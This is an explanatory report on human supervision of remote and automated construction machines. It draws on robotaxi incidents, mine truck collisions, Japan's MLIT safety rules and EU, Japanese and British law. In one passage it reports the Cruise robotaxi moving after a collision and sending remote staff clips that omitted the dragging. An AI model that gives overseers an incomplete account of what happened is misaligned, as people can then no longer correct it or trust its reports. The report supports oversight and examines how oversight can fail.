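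By late January, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. Some incidents may involve remote answers, some software, and some both.

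Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses doesn't help a company decide how to design the question a machine asks when it requests help. The claim may be true, and the Waymo car was only one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning.

A software fix can also shift risk to the office. A car or truck that stops more readily in doubtful cases will probably ask for help more often, so the accuracy of the answers matters more. Anyone who makes a machine more cautious should check the quality of the office's answers at the same time.

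### Joining a scene cold

A person in the cab has seen how a situation developed, while a remote supervisor often starts with a stationary picture. Mutzenich, who studied how remote operators build situation awareness, considers it inevitable that they will have less of it than someone in the vehicle.

In one of her experiments, participants watched 360-degree driving videos either in a headset or on a screen, and they made choices about the scene faster and more accurately with the headset. Similarly, Chae and colleagues found that a headset reduced collisions when people operated a simulated excavator on a slope. However, a supervisor who answers occasional questions has to put the headset on first, which could easily take longer than the time it saves. A headset is better suited to long periods of direct driving.

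Mutzenich found that awareness was worse with a rear-view picture. This suggests that an intervention request should not include every available camera view, because a person who has just joined has to work out how the views fit together as well as what is happening.

Her study closest to construction compared flat and curved monitors for operating a forklift remotely. Its qualitative findings suggest that one strength of remote operation is that the video feeds can be varied. For example, a supervisor could switch to a camera on a mast, which a driver in the cab could not use. Together, these studies suggest that it is better to let supervisors choose between views than to show them every view all the time.

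In *Far Out*, Graf (2024) collected requirements from operators, then designed and evaluated displays for teleoperated cars, including two for the takeover request itself. Another program showed what had, or might have, triggered the request. This could spare an operator from searching the whole picture for the problem, although a machine that has misread the scene will show the wrong cause.

Graf also developed a system that chooses the camera based on the operator's head position and gaze. She doesn't have to select a feed by hand, but the system responds only to where she is already looking, so it might not show her a hazard behind the machine if nothing prompts her to turn her head.

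The fourth design, the Predictive Corridor, shows where the vehicle is about to be and the area it would travel through if the network failed. A version for an excavator would need to include the areas swept by the boom and rear counterweight, because an excavator can hit someone even when it isn't driving.

Times measured with cars or drones are poor estimates for construction. Regaining awareness is likely to take longer on a building site than the 5 seconds in the drone studies, because the supervisor may have to judge soft ground, a suspended load or a trench dug that morning. Public roads also have painted lanes and common rules that help someone new to the scene understand it, while a site's haul road may have moved since the day before.

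A contractor can measure its own takeover times by adapting Mutzenich's factual questions. The supervisor opens a staged request and says where the nearest person is, why the machine stopped and what would happen if it moved. Timing stops when all three answers are correct. A fast wrong answer should count as an error, because timing button presses alone would reward guessing.

Construction sites have two advantages over public roads. A stopped machine on a closed site usually inconveniences fewer people than a stopped car at a junction, so it can wait longer for help. The supervisor can also often ask a foreman to walk over and look, as long as the foreman stays clear of the machine until somebody has locked it.

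### What a good request contains

A request for help should begin with video of the seconds before the machine stopped. If a man walked behind a spoil heap eight seconds before the stop, ten seconds of video would show him, but a still picture of a truck beside the heap would not. The supervisor can watch the video at double speed.

The Cruise case supports this and also shows that it matters when the clip ends. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision. A 14-second video followed about three minutes later, but it also left out the dragging. Anyone relying on either video could reasonably have thought the car stopped where it hit the woman. The replay should therefore run up to the present and continue directly into the live picture, with a clear mark where the live picture begins.

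The request should then state the software's conclusion, any remaining uncertainty and its next action. "Object ahead, probably soil, 60%; person not ruled out; will wait" is more useful to the supervisor than "Truck stopped: help needed" because it shows her what to check. In the Cruise case, the message "side impact, pulling over" would have contradicted a video of a woman hitting the front of the car. It would have come too late to prevent the dragging, but might have alerted staff to the error sooner. Graf's display of the trigger has a similar purpose.

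The supervisor also needs a view that the software did not select. The software will normally choose the camera that shows what it detected, so the picture tends to confirm what it reported. Another camera may already show the missing information. The Cruise car's wide-angle left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

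Mutzenich's rear-view result is a reason to add only one extra camera view and to choose it by a fixed rule. For a machine that has hit something, the extra view could come from the camera that best shows the ground around the wheels or tracks. For a bulldozer about to reverse, the rear camera should be the main picture and the front camera the extra one.

The supervisor should be able to answer "I cannot tell" as easily as "yes" or "no". If six machines together send 20 questions a shift about whether something is safe to pass, a supervisor who answers 98% correctly will still give a wrong answer about once every two and a half shifts. Many of these errors will come from pictures she was unsure about, and if she has to choose "yes" or "no", the machine receives her guess as a definite permission or refusal.

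The evidence for this option is indirect. The Austin case shows how much can depend on a bare "No", but the NTSB doesn't say whether the assistant felt unsure. The option also reduces output, because the machine stays stopped while somebody finds a better view. If supervisors choose it often, the contractor should first improve the cameras or the questions, since reprimanding supervisors would teach them to guess.

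Finally, the machine should stay stopped until its software has checked that the supervisor's answer fits its current sensor data. Koopman argues for waiting because the Cruise car moved before anyone could assess the scene. But waiting for an answer is not enough, since the Waymo car moved after it received one. If a supervisor says that no person is present but the laser scanner still detects something person-sized, the machine should ask again and send a closer picture.

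The supervisor's answer should also expire. If she sees an empty road and takes 15 seconds to answer "clear", a surveyor may have stepped onto it in the meantime. Transmission delay adds slightly to this gap. The answer should apply only to the scene she saw, and a new person or vehicle in the path should cancel it.

A second person should confirm the answer for the most dangerous decisions, such as moving a machine that may have struck someone. If each of two people wrongly approved one movement in 50, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve the same movement only once in 2,500. But their errors won't be independent if they look at the same blurred picture. The second person should therefore use another camera or, better, be on site and able to see the ground under the machine from a safe distance.

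The same caution applies when the supervisor hands control back to the machine. If she has moved the excavator two metres and left its bucket full, its old plan no longer fits. The software should locate the machine again, make a new plan and show her the first movement. The machine should start only when she gives a separate command, because she may have let go of the levers just to answer the phone.

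## Safeguards on site, staffing and practice drills

A supervisor who is freeing a stuck excavator can't also watch a bulldozer, and the bulldozer may not alert the office before it reaches a surveyor in its path. The site therefore needs protections that work even if nobody in the office notices a problem.

### Protections that work without the office

| Protection | What triggers it | How it fails |
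|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | Nothing, because it keeps people out all the time | Somebody steps over the cones, or the work moves and the cones don't |
| Gate | Opening it stops the machines inside, if it has an interlock | Somebody props it open or walks in behind a truck |
| Geofence, a boundary that exists only in software | The machine's measured position crosses the line | The position or map is wrong, or the machine skids past the line |
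| Person detection | A sensor registers someone within a set distance | A spoil heap, dust or a dead zone hides the person |
| Local stop button | Somebody presses it | Nobody is close enough, or its radio link has failed |
| Speed limit | It applies all the time, or in marked places | Wet or sloping ground lengthens the braking distance |

An exclusion zone should come first because it doesn't have to detect anyone or react in time, but how well it works depends on what marks it. MLIT points out in its 2023 guideline for field trials that a weak fence will not physically stop a large machine. Traffic cones physically stop neither people nor machines. Nobody on site can see a geofence, so MLIT tells contractors to check before work starts that the line in the software matches the one on the ground.

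Person detection has limits that a buyer may not be told about. A working group at JCMA (2021), Japan's construction machinery association, suggested product specifications list each sensor's dead zones and sources of interference, such as high-voltage lines and powerful radio transmitters. It also considered stickers to show what a machine's detector can do, but recorded a concern that workers would trust them too much. Some detectors work by sensing tags, so they cannot detect a visitor without one.

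A person is often the backup for a failed sensor. 澁谷, of Yokohama National University, led a government-funded hazard analysis of an imaginary site where someone works near an automated excavator. For six software or sensor faults that end with the excavator hitting the worker, the analysis lists only one existing control, a watcher who presses the emergency stop. A watcher may be able to stop the excavator in time when it moves slowly past its target, but probably not when it swings.

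A speed limit makes most of the other protections more effective. If a bulldozer's own sensors and controls take 0.6 seconds to react, then with the braking assumed earlier, it stops in about 3.6 metres from 10 km/h and 1.3 metres from 5 km/h. But a limit on travel speed doesn't reduce the danger from an excavator that swings on the spot.

### Japan's zones for automated work

MLIT's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024) gives contractors a standard way to arrange these protections, though they may substitute others that reduce the risk as much. It divides the site as follows:

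- **Unmanned area:** Automated machines work here, and people normally stay out.
- **Restricted area:** This surrounds the unmanned area and is wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly. People normally stay out of it too.
- **Manned area:** People drive ordinary machines here, and automated and remotely driven machines normally stay out.
- **Relay zone:** A driven machine may enter this part of the boundary briefly, for example a truck collecting soil. The driver must stay in the cab, and nobody may enter on foot.

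The restricted area is necessary because a machine that leaves its zone travels some distance before it stops. The 2023 guideline explains that neither an automatic stop nor a watcher's command can save someone standing right beside the boundary. The rules don't specify a width and require only that the space suit the machine. In the bulldozer example, 5 metres would be enough if the geofence works. If the supervisor has to stop the bulldozer, it needs the 8 metres calculated earlier, and far more if she is looking at another screen. A contractor can leave out the restricted area where a strong barrier or the terrain would physically stop the machine.

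Before work starts, the contractor has to set the order in which machines enter, where an operator switches each one from manual to automatic, and what to check first, such as the accuracy of satellite positioning. The contractor also needs a procedure for machines leaving. A machine that stopped because it lost its connection may restart only after its surroundings have been checked, and starting the engine must not by itself set the machine moving.

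If the unmanned area moves, everyone concerned must know beforehand where and when, because someone might otherwise rely on cones marking the old area. Such moves can be frequent. MLIT describes a road project in western Japan where an automated roller worked in an area 150 metres long and 35 metres wide, on a 1,100-metre site. When the roller finished compacting one area, the crew moved the zone and a portable control room along the site.

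The rules give duties to manufacturers, sellers, contractors and users, and one company may have several of these roles. The contractor does most of the practical work, including the zones, inspections, training and emergency plan. Machines must have an emergency stop and must stop automatically if they lose connection. Monitoring the boundary is only "desirable", although a contractor who monitors it must name the person responsible. The rule on person detection is weaker still, since it is only desirable to consider whether a machine needs it.

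Risk assessment has six steps. The contractor would identify that the surveyor may enter the bulldozer's work area to reach a stake, estimate how badly and how often this could hurt him, and decide how urgent the risk is compared with others. It would then try to remove the risk, perhaps by surveying with a drone. If that proved impossible, it would reduce the risk by parking the bulldozer while he works. It would write the measure into the work plan and repeat the assessment whenever the plan or the conditions change.

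MLIT has since issued version 2.0, dated March 2025. The main change is a second risk assessment, done by the manufacturer. According to MLIT, the manufacturer has to identify hazards while designing the machine, reduce them, and tell the contractor about any that remain. This is sensible, since a contractor can't discover a sensor's dead zone from the work plan. The revision doesn't set out how people and automated machines could share a space, and in March 2026 MLIT still listed rules for mixed work for future study.

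The evidence that the zones work is encouraging but limited. The four projects that tried version 1.0 in fiscal 2024 reported to MLIT that they had barricaded the unmanned and restricted areas. The ministry found no serious accidents on the trial projects of fiscal 2024 and 2025, but there were at most 13 projects across the two years. Even if each had a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 13 projects.

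### How collisions with autonomous mine trucks happen

Mines have run driverless trucks for longer, and their accidents show how a zone can fail even when every machine works as designed. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart at an open pit. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked it on the ground. The water cart's driver, coming the other way, did not know the truck's assigned path.

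The turn would have looked normal on the operator's screen. 澁谷's hazard analysis uses a method designed for this kind of accident, in which the controller and the machine both work but the controller's picture doesn't match reality. A remote supervisor is more likely to face this mismatch than someone who drives the haul road each morning.

On wet ground, a machine may not slow down when told to brake. In March 2019, after heavy rain, two autonomous trucks lost traction on a haul road at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine and collided. One was loaded and travelling at 27 km/h, and the other was empty and travelling at 14 km/h. Nobody was hurt. At 27 km/h, a truck needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and about 28 metres if mud halves the braking. A geofence or detector set for dry ground would then trigger braking too late, so the speed limit should fall as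 soon as it rains.

Stopped machines are also dangerous. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss in which a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two autonomous trucks stopped, as they should. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually. As the operators tried to board, both trucks drove forward.

A machine that has stopped after losing its connection is therefore not safe to climb aboard until someone isolates it, for example with a locked switch, so that no returning signal can move it. MLIT's rules recommend considering a switch that allows either automatic or manual operation, never both. After an autonomous truck and an excavator collided at the Goonyella mine in Queensland, the chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the collision involved no equipment defects, and the inspectorate urged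 mines to review how they start up after communications outages.

People also bypass entry controls. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who saw an empty truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could drive in for a quick inspection. A loaded truck, which apparently had a driver, hit them on their way out. Even supervisors had skipped the entry procedure, so training alone is a weak defence. An interlocked gate would at least have made the procedure harder to skip.

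Driven machines need particular care when they work beside automated ones. *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that a collision in New South Wales pushed an excavator and trapped its driver, who was not injured. Australia's Mining Monthly also reports that the state's regulator advised mines to put separation ahead of communication and work procedures after a haul truck reversed into a stationary bulldozer, whose operator had tried and failed to contact the truck's driver.

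These reports can't show whether autonomous trucks crash more or less often than driven ones, because they don't include the hours without accidents. A construction contractor can use them to identify situations to check: a changed route, fresh rain, a restart after an outage, and anyone with a reason to hurry through a gate.

### What ISO 17757 covers

Several of these failures lay in the arrangements around the truck, so a standard for the machine alone would not be enough. ISO 17757 (second edition, 2019) sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous earthmoving and mining machines throughout their working lives. It covers the machine's hardware and software, as well as the positioning, site maps, communications and supervisor's system it relies on. Ordinary remote control has its own standard, ISO 15817. Both standards are relevant to an excavator that digs by itself but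 needs a remote driver when it gets stuck.

Japan's rules refer contractors to a more general standard, ISO 12100, for risk assessment. The 2023 guideline also treats stopping a machine that leaves its area as a safety function, whether the machine stops automatically or on command from a person watching it. The more harm a failure of that function could cause, the more reliable it must be. A stop button in an ordinary phone app would probably not be reliable enough for a heavy bulldozer.

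### Barriers or detection on a crowded site

Bedrock Robotics relies mainly on detection, whereas Japan relies mainly on separation and treats detection as optional. The company claims that its excavators can work alongside other equipment and "do not require any operational barriers". If a person or unauthorised object gets too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear.

Bedrock has an advantage where space is short. If an excavator digs a pit 20 metres square, an 8-metre restricted area on every side more than triples the ground that the contractor has to keep clear, from 400 to about 1,300 square metres. Few city sites have that much to spare. Japan's record also provides little evidence about such sites, because MLIT planned to begin with simple sites that the public can't enter, such as those in the mountains.

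But detection also needs space. If the excavator takes 0.6 seconds to react and another second to stop swinging, a person walking towards it covers more than 2 metres before it stops. For a machine with a 10-metre reach, the detector has to act when anyone comes within about 12 metres. Workers laying pipes in a trench spend much of the day closer than that, so the excavator would have to either stand still or use a shorter distance that doesn't protect them. Bedrock's announcement doesn't specify what distance counts as "too close".

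"Until the area is clear" suggests that the excavator restarts when its sensors no longer detect anyone. If so, restarting would endanger a worker crouched undetected behind the tracks.

To support its claim, Bedrock would need to publish how often the excavator misses people who are kneeling, partly hidden, in the dark or in dust, and how far the bucket travels after each detection. An independent tester should stage approaches to the machine with dummies. If people come near the machine 20 times a day, a detector that misses one approach in 1,000 will miss someone about every 50 working days. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 staged approaches without a miss.

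Contractors also need evidence that barriers work, though it can be simpler. A barrier that workers climb over ten times a week gives little protection. A contractor could use independent cameras to count how often people cross the boundary, by day and at night, and to measure how long the boundary in the software differs from the markers after each move.

Neither side has published such figures. A contractor with room for barriers should keep them and add detection. Where there is no room, the safest substitute is to have people and machines work at different times, so that the excavator digs while the pipe crew is elsewhere and parks before the crew returns. This reduces output but doesn't depend on an untested detector.

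### People, radios and rules for stopping

One named person on site should be able to stop every machine without asking the office. This person needs a portable stop control that works from a distance, because approaching a malfunctioning bulldozer to press its stop button is dangerous. Developers who took part in the ministry's 2024 field tests wanted a control of this kind, and some wanted it to use a separate communication link. The person holding it should have no production target, because someone whose bonus depends on the day's output will hesitate to stop the machines.

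He also needs a direct voice channel to the supervisor. MLIT's rules require equipment for immediate contact in an emergency, such as two-way radios, and one developer wanted two-way voice to be compulsory. The radio shouldn't share a mast or power supply with the machines' network, because a failure of either would stop the machines and also cut off contact with the people who have to recover them. The crew should test the radio at the start of each shift.

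Warning lights on the machines help only if people know what they mean. The rules require a display of each machine's state, but developers told the ministry that companies use different colours and numbers of lamps, and that few people could interpret them all. Until there is a common code, a contractor that hires machines from two suppliers should make their lights match.

At a shift handover, the outgoing supervisor should tell the new one which protections are switched off, where today's boundary runs, who has permission to enter and which machines are waiting. Meanwhile, the site watcher can walk the boundary with a camera so that both supervisors can compare the video with the map. This check would have a fair chance of catching an unmarked intersection like the one in Western Australia. The 15-minute handover also gives the new supervisor time to build a mental picture of the work,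 as the plant operators Bainbridge described did.

Remote staff should visit the site before their first shift and again whenever the layout changes substantially. They can look for places the cameras don't cover and meet the people they will hear on the radio. These visits use up some of the travel time that a distant office saves, but a day's journey every month or two is still a much smaller burden than moving to the site.

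The supervisor needs a rule for suspending work when she can't see enough. Without one, she has to defend each stop to a manager. The 2023 guideline lists light, visibility, wind, weather, satellite reception and soil among the conditions that determine whether machines may run, and allows the most important of these conditions to control the machines directly. A contractor could put a person-sized board at the far edge of each restricted area. If the supervisor couldn't make out the board on screen for 30 seconds, the machines in that area would stop. The 30-second limit is a judgement, and a shorter one would suit a site with more people.

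### Which practices have been tested

| Practice | Best support for it |
|---|---|
| Short breaks for whoever watches the screens | Laboratory experiments on attention |
| Separating people from machines | Japanese trial works without a serious accident, and mine accident reports |
| Stopping on a lost connection | Use on trial works, with no comparison |
| Person detection on the machine | Use on trial works, with no published miss rate |
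| A named watcher and a direct radio | MLIT's rules and developers' opinions |
| Handovers, site visits, suspension rules and drills | Professional judgement |

Only the first row is based on controlled experiments, and those did not involve construction sites. The other rows should not be dropped for lack of such evidence, because some trials, such as letting people walk among unmanned bulldozers at half the sites, would be too dangerous to run. But contractors could safely compare different handovers or drill schedules, and should publish the results.

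### A drill with a hidden fault

This drill tests whether the supervisor catches a failure of the machine's detector. An unmanned bulldozer works along the inner edge of a restricted area 20 metres wide. Its detector normally stops it when anyone comes within 15 metres. Nobody is in the work area or the restricted area, and a trainer outside holds a stop control that the fault can't affect.

1. Late in the supervisor's watch, without warning, the trainer switches off the detector. Her screen continues to show it as working.
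2. A winch pulls a dummy on a sled from the outer edge towards the bulldozer at 1.4 metres a second. The clock starts when the dummy crosses that edge.
3. The trainer records when the supervisor first reacts, by speaking or pressing stop, and when the bulldozer comes to rest.
4. The winch stops at the inner edge. If the bulldozer is still moving, the trainer stops it and the supervisor has failed.

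The dummy takes about 14 seconds to cross the restricted area, so the supervisor passes if the bulldozer is at rest within 14 seconds. The picture delay, the command, the machine's response and the braking take about 2 seconds, which leaves her about 12 to notice the dummy, decide and press stop. She may be tempted to wait for the bulldozer to stop by itself, which it should do after about 4 seconds. If it doesn't, a supervisor who trusts it completely will still be waiting when the time runs out.

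To pass the drill, she must also report that the detector failed. Stopping one bulldozer protects one person, but every machine that received the same software update may have the same fault, and those machines should stay parked until somebody has checked them.

A supervisor who fails the drill isn't necessarily at fault. If the restricted area were only 8 metres wide, the dummy would cross it in less than 6 seconds, and she would have about 3.5 seconds to react. Someone watching several machines would often not react in time. Telling her to concentrate harder wouldn't give her more time, so the contractor should then widen the area, slow the bulldozer or give her fewer machines.

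A single pass is weak evidence that supervisors are reliable. To show with 95% confidence that they fail fewer than one drill in 20, a contractor needs 59 passes in a row, which would take four supervisors about 15 months at one drill each a month. Much more frequent drills could teach supervisors to distrust the detector, a risk Bainbridge raised about staged failures. Immediately after each drill, the trainer should tell the supervisor that it was a drill, give her both times, and switch the detector back on before anyone enters the area.

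## What the law asks of remote supervisors and who is responsible

After an accident, a regulator or court has to decide who should have prevented it. The European Union has written specific rules for machines with a remote supervisor. Japan regulates when a site's engineer may oversee a second site remotely, and Britain relies mostly on general workplace-safety duties.

### The supervisory function in EU law

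*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put to use in the European Union. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III requires autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant", to have a supervisory function, which links the machine to the person in the office.

This link must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, moving and positioned in its working area. It must also alert her to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires her to intervene. She may use the link only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must respond to these commands only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.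 If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

Read literally, the condition that the supervisor must be able to see the machine also applies to the stop command, so a frozen camera would disable the remote stop. The legislators can hardly have wanted this. The automatic stop recommended earlier, which halts the machine when the picture freezes, would avoid the problem.

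The three orders a supervisor may give don't include working the levers, so someone who frees a stuck bucket by remote control is a driver under the regulation, and stricter rules apply. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related fault occurs, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time (the heartbeat check described earlier). In Europe, the job that Bedrock advertised would therefore combine the legal roles of supervisor and driver.

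It is less clear how the law treats a supervisor's answer to a prompt from a machine. If she confirms that an object isn't a person and this releases a stopped truck, the cautious reading is that she has started the truck remotely. She would then need to see the truck's whole working area, not just a cropped picture of one object.

The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. This is defensible because the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's commands. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work inside an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Bedrock's approach and Japan's could each meet this last requirement.

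Section 3.2.4 sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise or how delayed the image on the display may be. A manufacturer could supply an excellent display for one bulldozer, and a contractor could then give one supervisor six of those displays to watch.

### When a contractor takes on the manufacturer's duties

Under the European Union's regulation, the manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, including those from planned software updates and from behaviour that changes as the machine becomes more autonomous. If several machines work as one coordinated system, the assessment must cover how they affect each other. The manufacturer also carries out the conformity assessment, the process of showing that the machine meets the requirements.

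A contractor that builds an automated machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties. A contractor that modifies somebody else's machine also has to carry out a new conformity assessment if the original manufacturer did not plan the change, the change creates or increases a hazard, and the machine therefore needs significant new protective measures.

Retrofit kits could easily meet this test. An ordinary excavator has a driver who looks out for pedestrians. If a kit removes the driver and the excavator then needs person detection connected to its safety controls, the conversion is probably a substantial modification. The kit's supplier and the contractor should agree in writing which of them will do the new assessment, since each might otherwise assume the other has done it.

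Manufacturers would normally use technical standards to judge what is good enough. Until the EU publishes harmonised standards for the regulation, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability. For remote supervision, it would be sensible to include the research on delay and attention. A manufacturer would find it hard to defend the assumption that a supervisor four hours into her shift reacts to a rare event within a second.

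### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

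- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it in a safe state

For a person detector on a bulldozer, the first duty would mean telling the supervisor about the sensor's dead zones. The duty about automation bias is harder to design for. A manufacturer could display "The detector may miss people" on the screen every morning, but the supervisor might read the warning and still rely too much on the detector.

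*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier, finds that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though some of its causes are outside the provider's control. These include workload, motivation and how an employer organises the work. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

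*Automation Bias in the AI Act* also doubts that authorities can enforce the duty. Proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often impossible. This should be easier on a construction site than in hiring, because a person either was or wasn't behind the bulldozer. It would still be hard to prove that the supervisor missed him because she trusted the software, since she might have been looking at another machine.

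Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. The vigilance decrement and the loss of manual skill don't appear in Article 14, although the European Parliament warned in an earlier opinion that people who work with automation miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

### How the 2026 changes affect construction machines

Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in construction machinery, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few other articles apply. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus does not change section 3.2.4 of that annex.

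| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, including some in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation, at the latest |

The new requirements will cover AI classed as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. Under the European Union's revised definition, a safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A detector that stops a bulldozer for pedestrians clearly qualifies. Software that orders truckloads to save fuel normally doesn't, but it would if a mistake could send a truck into an area where people work.

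The new AI requirements apply to a safety component only if the product is also of a kind that an outside body must assess. For AI, the relevant category in the Machinery Regulation is machine learning that performs safety functions and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a detector whose training ended before it left the factory. If it doesn't, many person detectors will fall outside the new AI requirements, although the general requirements for autonomous machines will still apply.

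An online guide to the change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the AI Act's protection as moved rather than dropped. This is fair for the design duties, but the list of articles that the Commission has to carry over does not include Article 26, which covers competent overseers. For construction machinery, a contractor's duty to choose and train its supervisors will therefore come mainly from national workplace law, which the Machinery Regulation leaves to member states.

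Software that monitors workers may come under Article 14 sooner and more directly than construction machinery, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes some monitoring of employees' behaviour. If a European contractor used camera alerts to identify and discipline workers who unclip their harnesses, that system could be subject to Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027, eight months before the AI requirements for machines such as bulldozers have to apply.

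### Japan's limits on covering two sites

Japan's construction law requires contractors to appoint an engineer to manage the technical side of each job. According to MLIT, this keeps out firms without qualified staff and prevents shoddy work. On contracts of 45 million yen or more, or 90 million for general building work, the engineer must normally be dedicated to one site.

According to MLIT's manual, as quoted by Nagasaki Prefecture, a "dedicated" engineer may not work on other sites and should normally work at the assigned one, but doesn't have to be there at all times. The engineer can leave for a meeting, a training course or a holiday.

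Since 13 December 2024, an engineer has been able to cover two such sites with the help of remote technology. MLIT lists eight conditions, all of which must be met:

- Each contract is worth less than 100 million yen, or 200 million for general building work.
- The engineer covers no more than two sites.
- The engineer can visit both in one day, and travel between them takes about two hours or less.
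- The work has no more than three tiers of subcontractors.
- Each site has a liaison person.
- The engineer can check the site's workforce through a digital system.
- The contractor keeps a written staffing plan.
- Equipment on site lets the engineer check conditions from elsewhere.

MLIT (2024) specifies that the two-hour travel limit applies when an accident or disaster happens at one of the sites. The liaison person needs at least a year's relevant experience on civil engineering and general building contracts. But according to the city of Shimotsuke's guidance on MLIT's rule, this person need not be dedicated to the site or stationed there.

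The attendance system has to show remotely when workers enter and leave. Osaka Prefecture prefers a national card-based system but accepts others that do the same. Shimotsuke rejects roll calls in a group chat and photographs of the attendance sheet, because the contractor must be able to tell who was on site at the moment of an accident. A remote machine supervisor would also benefit from such a list, because she would know how many people to look for.

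The permission can also end partway through a job. According to Kofu city's guidance on MLIT's exception, each site needs its own dedicated engineer again if the price reaches the limit or a fourth tier of subcontractors joins. A second exception lets a supervising engineer cover two sites if each has a full-time assistant engineer, but a contractor can't combine the two exceptions.

These rules apply to the engineer who manages the work, who does not have to be the person supervising the machines. They let the engineer replace some site visits with a camera, within narrow limits on the size and complexity of the job. They do not protect people from a moving bulldozer, because the engineer may be two hours away and the liaison person may also be absent.

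### Britain's general duties

Britain has no equivalent of section 3.2.4. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to avoid exposing other people to risks from their work. A contractor therefore owes a duty to the surveyor even if another firm employs him. Employees must also take reasonable care of anyone their acts or omissions at work may affect, including people on the other end of a video link.

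"Reasonably practicable" means that an employer can weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, but has to act unless that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If a fence around the bulldozer would have taken a day to put up, a contractor would struggle to argue that watching the machine on a screen was enough.

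A general duty applies to a new kind of machine from the first day, but it can leave a contractor unsure until after an accident whether six machines per supervisor was too many. The EU's rules give more detail about the machine, but they don't specify how many machines one person can supervise either.

### Do oversight duties protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of a human check makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility.

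Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public could review the decision. A contractor could do something similar by publishing the results of its drills before removing the drivers.

Green's argument applies only partly to construction machinery. He wrote about decisions such as those that courts and welfare offices make with software, where the human check is often the main safeguard. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to be safe without the supervisor's constant attention, so a manufacturer can't legally use her to excuse a missing detector. His criticism applies more strongly to the requirement for a "complete and accurate view". No camera system described so far provides one, and a certificate of compliance could make a contractor believe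 otherwise.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame after an accident falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system's behaviour. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

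Removing the human overseer would make responsibility even harder to assign. A bulldozer can't explain a decision or be disciplined for it, and a company can spread a decision across so many departments that no one person made it. A named overseer with real authority can refuse to start work, and everyone knows whom to ask afterwards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly reflects this idea by requiring that overseers be able to override the system or choose not to use it.

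This reply is convincing only if supervisors can use their authority in practice. A supervisor who is formally allowed to stop the machines, but has to justify every lost hour to a manager, is responsible for safety without real power to stop work. An investigator can check this by asking how often supervisors suspended work in the past six months and what happened to them afterwards. If none did, either the site was unusually safe or supervisors didn't feel free to stop work.

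### Four seconds, a partial view and five other machines

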